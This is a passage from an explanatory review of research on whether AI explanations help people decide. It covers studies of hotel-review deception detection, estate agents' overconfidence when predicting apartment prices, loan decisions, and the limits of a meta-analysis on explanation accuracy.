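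This second route is a counterexample to Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people check the answer. Learning that the blood test mattered lets the doctor know when to use other knowledge, even though it doesn't reveal whether a patient has the disease. Guo and colleagues make the same objection and add that even a general warning that a model is unreliable could be useful in this way.

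Guo and colleagues also propose estimating the possible benefit of an explanation before testing it. The researcher records what people decide without the explanation, then calculates how much useful information those decisions leave unused. In the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help. In the experiment on beer and book reviews, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and they contained almost no useful information that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues made these calculations after the experiments, so they haven't yet shown that the method can predict a new result.

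### Knowing when to hand over a case

An explanation can change people's confidence as well as their accuracy. The fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions, but an explanation can also make people more realistic about their own ability.

Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing (Not) to Know* with 149 German estate agents. For each of four apartments, the agents either predicted the listing price themselves or handed the prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. Before starting, half of them saw global explanations, which were charts of how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the AI's predictions. The agents got no explanations of the AI's predictions for the four apartments.

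| Average | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own predictions they expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 |

A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price. The agents' accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.22), so their overconfidence fell mainly because they lowered their expectations. Their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly either, so they were apparently reassessing their own ability.

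A second experiment asked 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Across the two experiments, people with explanations handed over more cases and were better at choosing which ones. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, an estate agent who sees that the AI gives great weight to something the agent had ignored has a reason for doubt.

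These results are compatible with the fraud experiments. The fraud analysts saw the score and its local explanation, then rated their confidence in the decision they had just made. The estate agents rated their own ability after seeing a global explanation and before handling a case. Someone could become less confident about working alone while trusting the decisions they make with help more.

Lower confidence was useful here because the estate agents were so overconfident. An expert who expected to be right 80% of the time, and was, would be worse off if the charts caused needless doubt. Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that confidence that is realistic on average isn't enough. A loan officer may know that one prediction in three is wrong without knowing which ones, and would then hand over the wrong cases.

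Their experiments are also relevant to planners, such as a manager at the bank who makes a similar choice when deciding which groups of money-laundering alerts software should close. A global explanation might help with that choice even if a list of reasons beside each alert would not help an investigator. But the participants were deciding about their own work, while a planner has to judge how well other people would do.

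### What the averages leave out

The tasks in Haag's meta-analysis include deciding whether mushrooms are edible, spotting rotten strawberries, naming species of wild bee and predicting whether borrowers will repay. Researchers can give most of these tasks to members of the public. One article tested a medical group on neurological diagnoses, alongside a group from the general population. In the new analysis of generative AI, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so averages that rely on crowdworkers may understate how much professionals gain from it. This result does not show whether professionals also gain more from explanations.

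Haag's rules for including studies made the results comparable but excluded much of the evidence from workplaces. The fraud experiments with three analysts would not qualify, because the same people worked with and without explanations. The apartment-price experiments would not qualify either, because the answer was an amount. Haag counted only accuracy, so the results would not show whether explanations slowed people down or made them overconfident.

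The pooled accuracy also depends on how often the researchers let the model be wrong. An explanation that just makes people agree with the model more often could improve their decisions when the model is good and worsen them when it is bad, so the average effect could be close to zero.

Nearly all the pooled experiments put participants in the position of an operator deciding one case at a time. A planner's success would be measured by something like the number of frauds a team finds in a week, and a reviewer's by the number of faults found in a model. Haag also excluded 15 reports that asked people to predict what a model would do, which is closer to a reviewer's work than most of the remaining tasks. The small average effect is therefore reason to doubt that a list of reasons will make an operator more accurate, but it is almost no evidence about what explanations do for planners and reviewers.
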